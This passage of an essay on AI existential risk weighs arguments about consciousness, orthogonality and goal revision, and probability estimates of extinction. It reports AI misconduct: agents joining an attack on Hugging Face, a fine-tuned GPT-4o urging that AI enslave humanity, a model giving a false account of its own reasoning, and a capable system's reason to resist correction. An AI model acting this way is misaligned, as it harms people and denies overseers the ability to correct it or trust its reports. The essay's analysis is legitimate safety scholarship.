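The neuroscientist Michael Graziano draws the opposite conclusion. VanRullen quotes him as calling consciousness "the root of empathy" and saying that without it "our computers are sociopaths". Empathy in this sense means sharing another being's feelings as well as recognising them. A machine that felt nothing might work out how much pain a plan would cause without being bothered by it. Graziano therefore thinks it is urgent to make machines conscious.

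VanRullen treats this as conceivable but does not claim that anyone has shown it. He thinks consciousness is probably necessary for empathy but may not be enough. A machine might also need a body somewhat like ours, an ability to model other minds, or an equivalent of mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. He reports that at least two AI companies aim to promote artificial consciousness, partly to reduce existential risk.

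VanRullen notes that humans, who are conscious and presumably empathetic, still built nuclear weapons and warmed the planet. Hoel adds that nobody knows how to give a machine a particular feeling, such as a mother's love. He also thinks a machine with an enjoyable life would have more reason to resist losing it.

Calling an unconscious machine a sociopath also assumes that it is like a person in other ways. A human sociopath lacks sympathy and may also want money or status, but a machine could lack sympathy without wanting either. Lacking empathy removes a restraint but doesn't supply a motive, so it matters most when the machine already has some other reason to do harm.

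Empathy is one of several restraints that people rely on. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as saying that members of an intelligent social species may be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". Such a machine would not hold a grudge, but it would also feel no shame when people disapproved of it. The paper accepts that Bostrom has shown such a mind is possible, but warns against treating this as evidence that one is likely.

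People also judge whether to trust someone by comparing them with other people they have known. MIRI expects intuitions about human personality types to fail when applied to an AI that engineers build from scratch. This is an equally good reason to doubt fears of a power-hungry robot and Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate, since both imagine the AI as a human character. MIRI thinks it is more useful to ask how often wild species treat humans as friends, and how often as obstacles or food.

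Deceit may be especially hard to judge in a mind unlike ours. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, its account was false, but the researchers found no sign that it was trying to mislead anyone. A person who gives a false account of something they have just done is usually lying or confused, and we look for a motive or signs of nerves. Those clues are not much use with a model. But the researchers could examine the model's internal activity to find out how it had really added the numbers, which nobody can do with a human liar. Whether an unfamiliar mind is more dangerous in this respect depends on how good such methods become and whether they keep working on systems that are better than people at deception.

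### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, present a dilemma for anyone who fears a superintelligence with a stupid goal. They think the usual argument for existential risk has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

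Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In (1) it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, and in (2) it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If the word changes meaning, the conclusion does not follow.

They therefore try using one meaning, general intelligence, in both premises. People can step back from what they are doing and ask whether it is worthwhile. An adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win, or may stop the game because something more important has come up. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and give it up. A system with more general intelligence than any human should be able to do the same, so (2) looks doubtful.

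Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program such as Deep Blue cannot consider anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider a much wider range of facts. It could then realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear superintelligence expect such a program to be able to think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but they do not seem to expect it to think that it is responsible for its actions, or that stabbing people hurts them. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If they are right, a machine clever enough to be an existential threat would probably also be able to correct its own goals.

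Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe, and they say they may have missed a sound argument for existential risk. A highly capable instrumental system could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could certainly think about its final goal, but it would need some standard for judging whether another goal was better, and the standard it has is its present goal. Suppose that an AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips, *P*, and is considering whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It will switch only if

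E(*P* | switch) > E(*P* | keep),

where E is the number of paperclips it expects. An AI that devotes itself to ecosystems will usually make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

In exceptional cases, an AI would give up its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximiser switches to another goal. If the maximiser switches, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser then gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

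Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is false. AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go player, could understand that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and could predict the suffering it would cause. But this would not change its plans, because by assumption it cares only about winning at Go.

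Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he doubts it but does not rule it out.

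Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans revise their goals. But people usually do this by appealing to something else they care about, as when a gambler stops for the sake of his children. A machine with a single goal would have nothing else to appeal to. Häggström's reply applies less clearly to a machine with many loosely connected goals, which might revise some of them as people do.

Existing systems seem able to have moral thoughts, as Müller and Cannon would expect, but these thoughts do not reliably determine what the systems do. One of OpenAI's agents refused on moral grounds to attack Hugging Face, while many others joined the attack.

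### A future without experience

Even a machine that discovered the correct morality might not spare people. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, were objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

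However unwelcome that future would be to us, it would at least contain a great deal of pleasure. In the same book, Bostrom imagines a very advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious. It would have economic and technological marvels and no one to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. If *H* is the value of the future that people would have had, and *M* is the value of the machines' future, then replacing people with machines loses

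*H* − *M*.

If only experience has value and the machines are not conscious, *M* is zero and everything is lost. If the machines are conscious and live well, their lives make up part of the loss. People who find value in knowledge or beauty that nobody experiences might put *M* above zero even for unconscious machines. Conscious machines might also suffer, perhaps on an enormous scale. *M* could then be negative, and a future without experience would be better.

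If machines can never be conscious, the worst outcome of a takeover is less likely in one respect, because the machines could not suffer, but our successors also could not have lives worth living. Whether machines can be conscious affects how likely a takeover is only through what people and machines believe about it. If everyone were certain, as Hoel hopes, that machines felt nothing, fewer people would be willing to let machines replace us.

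### How alien current systems are

A language model can learn how an ambitious person talks and behaves without having evolved, because developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which describes ambition, envy and revenge as well as kindness. A powerful AI might therefore have motives like a person's, contrary to what everyone discussed so far has assumed.

An experiment reported in 2025 by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues suggests that models can acquire something like a character this way. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, the user asked for help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples were about politics, morality or AI. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

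On eight such questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become hostile. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the examples implied about whoever was writing it.

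In a study published the same year, researchers at OpenAI, including Miles Wang, looked for the cause. They compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after this kind of training and found a pattern that had grown stronger. In the model's original training data, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers artificially strengthened it in a normal model, the model gave harmful answers. When they weakened it in a retrained model, harmful answers became less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

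These experiments are limited because Betley's team chose the eight questions, and because saying that AI should enslave people is very different from trying to do it. The results also don't show that the model wanted anything in Searle's sense. But they weaken Pinker's argument, because they show that a system without testosterone or ancestors can pick up a domineering manner from its training text.

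These findings are also somewhat encouraging, because the character was familiar enough for people to recognise, and the researchers could find it inside the model and suppress it. An alien motive might have been much harder to notice.

Making a model less human-like could have side effects, too. Hoel cites a 2026 paper by Junsol Kim and colleagues as some evidence that changing whether a model attributes consciousness to itself can make its responses less human-like. The effects extended to topics such as religion and animal consciousness. Hoel suspects that pushing a model to contradict its training data might have these effects anyway, and that a justified belief would affect the model differently. Nobody has tested that yet. If he is wrong, persuading a model that it feels nothing might also weaken whatever concern for people it had learned from human writing.

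Developers train today's systems on rewards as well as human text, so we can't assume the systems are simply human-like. The more companies rely on rewards instead of human text, the less the systems' motives may resemble ours.

### Which differences matter

| Difference from humans | How it could make a system safer | How it could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No evolved wish to dominate | It does not seek power for its own sake | People may wrongly assume that it will not seek power as a means |
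| No consciousness | It has no welfare of its own to defend | It cannot share anyone's pain, and nobody benefits if it replaces us |
| No shame, loyalty or resentment | It bears no grudges | Disapproval does not restrain it |
| Unfamiliar inner workings | Researchers can examine them directly | People misjudge its character and honesty |
| A goal that reflection does not change | It keeps a good goal | It keeps a bad one |

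The most reassuring difference is that a system may lack the human drives for rivalry and status, which cause a good deal of human violence. But this depends on how engineers make the system, and a model that learns from human writing may pick up some of these drives. A lack of consciousness mainly affects how bad a takeover would be, though it also removes one class of motives for attempting it. Unfamiliar inner workings are probably a disadvantage for now, because people can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large model.

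A capable system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to avoid correction, and none of these differences removes that reason. It depends on the system's goal and abilities, so it would apply no matter how much or how little the system resembled us.

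## How certain the argument must be to justify dismissing the risk

"The risk is zero", "the risk is lower than people fear" and "the risk does not deserve attention now" are different conclusions, and an argument can be strong enough for one of them and far too weak for another. A sceptic might overlook this difference by saying that the appeal to the human mind does not have to be a proof, because if it is probably right, there is probably no danger and people should worry about something else.

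### An illustrative calculation

Imagine a reader who is 99 per cent sure that no machine can exactly replicate a human mind. She is also 90 per cent sure that, if so, every machine lacks some property that the danger requires, which is the linking premise. Call these probabilities *a* and *b*. Nobody has measured either of them, and they serve here only to show how the argument works. She thinks the whole argument is right with probability

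*a* × *b* = 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891.

If the argument is right, there is no risk. If it is wrong, she is left with the risk *r* that she believed in before she heard it. Her new estimate is therefore

*r* × (1 − *ab*).

For *r*, she might use a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. The argument removes about 89 per cent of that, which leaves about 0.5 per cent, or 1 chance in 180.

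With *a* fixed at 99 per cent, changing *b* gives:

| Confidence in the linking premise | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

By contrast, raising *a* to 100 per cent while *b* stays at 90 per cent lowers the remaining risk only from 0.545 to 0.5 per cent. Even a perfect proof that nobody can copy a brain would therefore reduce this reader's estimate of the risk only slightly.

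Ninety per cent is also high confidence for the linking premise, which combines the claim that machines cannot have the property with the claim that the danger requires it. She would need to be about 95 per cent sure of each. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that machines cannot be conscious, but only 20 per cent sure that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious, should be 16 per cent sure of both claims together, which leaves a risk of 4.2 per cent.

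The calculation may be too favourable to the sceptics. Some of the researchers had presumably heard the argument that machines cannot be like us, and allowed for the chance that it is right in their answers. If so, the risk in the case where the sceptics are wrong must be higher than 5 per cent.

### Why an impossibility argument does not give zero

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula behind this calculation. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that some reassuring argument is sound. Then

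P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

An expert who calls a catastrophe impossible is saying only that it cannot happen if their argument is sound. The argument may be flawed, and the catastrophe could then still happen. When the risk under a sound argument is very small, the risk from a flawed one can make up nearly all of the total. In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million.

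Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. If our reader trusted the appeal to the human mind as much as a paper with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, she would still put the risk at 0.05 per cent. That much trust seems generous for arguments that philosophers have disputed for decades.

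Doubt about the argument can only raise the estimated risk, because the argument puts the risk at zero and a probability cannot be lower than zero. This is fair, since doubt about an argument that catastrophe is certain would lower the estimate in the same way.

A sceptic can strengthen the case by offering several independent arguments, because the risk remains only if all of them fail. Two that each have an even chance of being right would together remove three-quarters of the risk. However, the arguments from consciousness, goals and general intelligence are not fully independent, since Landgrebe and Smith's case partly relies on the claim that computers have no will.

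Anyone who has any doubt about the argument cannot conclude that the risk is zero. It is much easier to defend the claim that the risk is lower than people fear, because any confidence in the linking premise lowers the estimate somewhat. But a reduction from 5 to 4.5 per cent, for example, would not reassure many people.

### Small probabilities of vast harm

Many sceptics would say that a 0.5 per cent chance matters only because the imagined harm is so enormous, and that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. They usually compare it to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

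The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He mainly argues against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading priority, but he also thinks the case for a large near-term risk from AI lacks evidence. He quotes a blogger who supposes a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would save an expected 10<sup>28</sup> lives, far more than any ordinary good deed.

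Thorstad answers that anyone can name unlikely disasters. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another. Anyone who gives one of them a probability of 1 per cent therefore has to argue for that figure. The combined probability also falls quickly when an argument needs several such steps, since three independent steps at 1 per cent each give one in a million.

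The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that his 1 per cent figure only illustrated how expected value works. He argued that showing a claim is unproven does not show that its probability is negligible. He also finds the carols far less credible than the scenarios that worry longtermists. Both accept that the dispute has to be about how likely the scenarios are.

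Bengio answers that the losses need not be infinite to matter, and that probabilities of 5 per cent are "not Pascal's wager territory". The same is true of 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe killed all 8.3 billion people now alive, a 0.5 per cent risk would amount to more than 40 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a billion. To reduce a 5 per cent risk to 1 in a billion, the reader would have to be 99.999998 per cent sure of the sceptic's argument.

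### Where the starting figure comes from

Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to the 5 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of extinction by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no past cases and no comparable theory to base them on.

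In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record of forecasting other questions does not establish whose estimate of this risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. By a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

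Newer figures are higher but no better founded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median rose to 10 per cent in the latest round of the researchers' survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Only about a tenth of the people invited responded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

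Bengio agrees that surveys alone cannot drive policy, but thinks experts' intuitions are still informative, as economists' long-range forecasts are. He puts more weight on arguments without numbers, such as the argument that a capable system might have reason to resist being switched off. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends using such probabilities in policy.

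Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 0.5 per cent is not a measurement. A reader who started from the superforecasters' figure would end at 0.04 per cent, and one who started from the latest survey would end at 1.1 per cent. But the argument removes 89 per cent of the risk in each case, so the linking premise is equally important whichever figure she uses. And if nobody can estimate the risk, there is no basis for calling it negligible.

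### Attention and present harms

Even if a risk is real, working on it may not be the best use of people's time and money. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price answers that people can care about both present and future risks, and that any sensible regulation of AI would have to deal with both. Bengio compares the editorial's demand to telling people not to discuss climate change because doing so might distract from child labour. He adds that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want governments to intervene.

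These replies are good reasons to let people discuss the risk, but a budget is finite. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Counting only people alive today, and assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 83,000 expected lives saved, at about 12,000 dollars each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. On these figures, saving a life costs less through malaria programmes, and reducing the 83,000 by 89 per cent to account for the sceptic's argument would make the gap much wider.

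This is the best argument that the risk does not deserve attention now. It could easily fail, because Greaves and MacAskill gave a lower bound and the true chance might be many times higher. They would also count future people, which could make the spending on AI look far better.

Thorstad also argues that a high risk of extinction every century makes surviving this one less valuable, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, compared with 99 if it is 1 per cent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that superintelligence is not a risk that people run again every century. Either it is possible or it is not, and people who survived its arrival might be much safer afterwards.

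In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad asks for balance and an end to exaggeration, but says people should still take existential threats seriously.

### Newport on a fantasy that does damage

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport answered them in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

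Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence. He says that making language models larger will not be enough, and that hoping they will improve themselves is a way to avoid technical details. His title is stronger than his argument, since he writes that "we don't even know if they're possible". That is a reason to doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, but, as MIRI points out, not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that nobody can.

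He still sees reason for concern. He thinks companies that believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do, and he blames this attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. He compares the attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will win a contest before it crashes. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants someone to intervene.

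Newport's account of the companies' motives relies partly on unnamed sources, and he grants that OpenAI may also have wanted to impress investors. But even if he is wrong about why they took the risk, his position is consistent, because a person can think superintelligence is a fantasy and still want to restrain the companies pursuing it.

### Dangers that need no superintelligence

The researchers' survey asked about extinction or similarly severe and lasting loss of human power from future advances in AI. It did not ask only about superintelligence acting by itself, so the starting figure may include disasters that people cause with AI. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a superintelligence and 1 from misuse. The sceptic's argument applies only to the 4, so the remaining risk is

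4 × 0.109 + 1 = 1.4 per cent,

which is more than twice the earlier result.

Yampolskiy considers deliberate misuse the hardest case for sceptics, because even if machines do not become dangerous by accident, someone could still build a dangerous one on purpose. Searle accepted this. Bengio also worries that a government or company could use powerful AI to entrench itself. Neither kind of misuse would require a machine that resembled a human mind.

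An AI system acting by itself might not need to be a superintelligence to be dangerous either. Bengio points out that a system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which might then build something more capable. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the attempt to build more capable systems must fail at some point, but the copies could already do a good deal of harm.

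Forecasters take smaller disasters seriously. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and named weapons and cyberattacks most often among their chief concerns. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. They are also guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about expert opinion apply to some extent.

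Physical obstacles may prevent the worst of these disasters. In the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. This is a good reason to doubt that any AI, human-like or not, could easily cause a plague.

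### Who has to prove what

Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price sees AI as more like the emergency room. Bengio similarly wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

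Narayanan and Kapoor favour a standard closer to the court's. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI development must justify their estimates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly argues in Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Sceptics also have trouble meeting that requirement, since nobody can yet test whether a system able to out-plan humanity would have to be conscious.

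How much proof of the risk is needed should depend on the proposed policy. Testing AI systems before release and keeping them away from other companies' servers would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, so these measures need little proof. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help across a range of possible risks. A ban on further development needs a much stronger case because it could delay medical treatments, as Bengio admits.

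Someone who opposes even cheap precautions because machines cannot copy the human mind also needs a strong case. Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. To reduce a 5 per cent risk to that level, they would have to be 99.9998 per cent sure of the sceptic's argument. That standard may be too strict, since few new technologies could meet it at the start. NASA's managers aimed for a looser standard with the Space Shuttle, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, but even that would require 99.98 per cent certainty. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the Shuttle's real risk was about 1 in 100.
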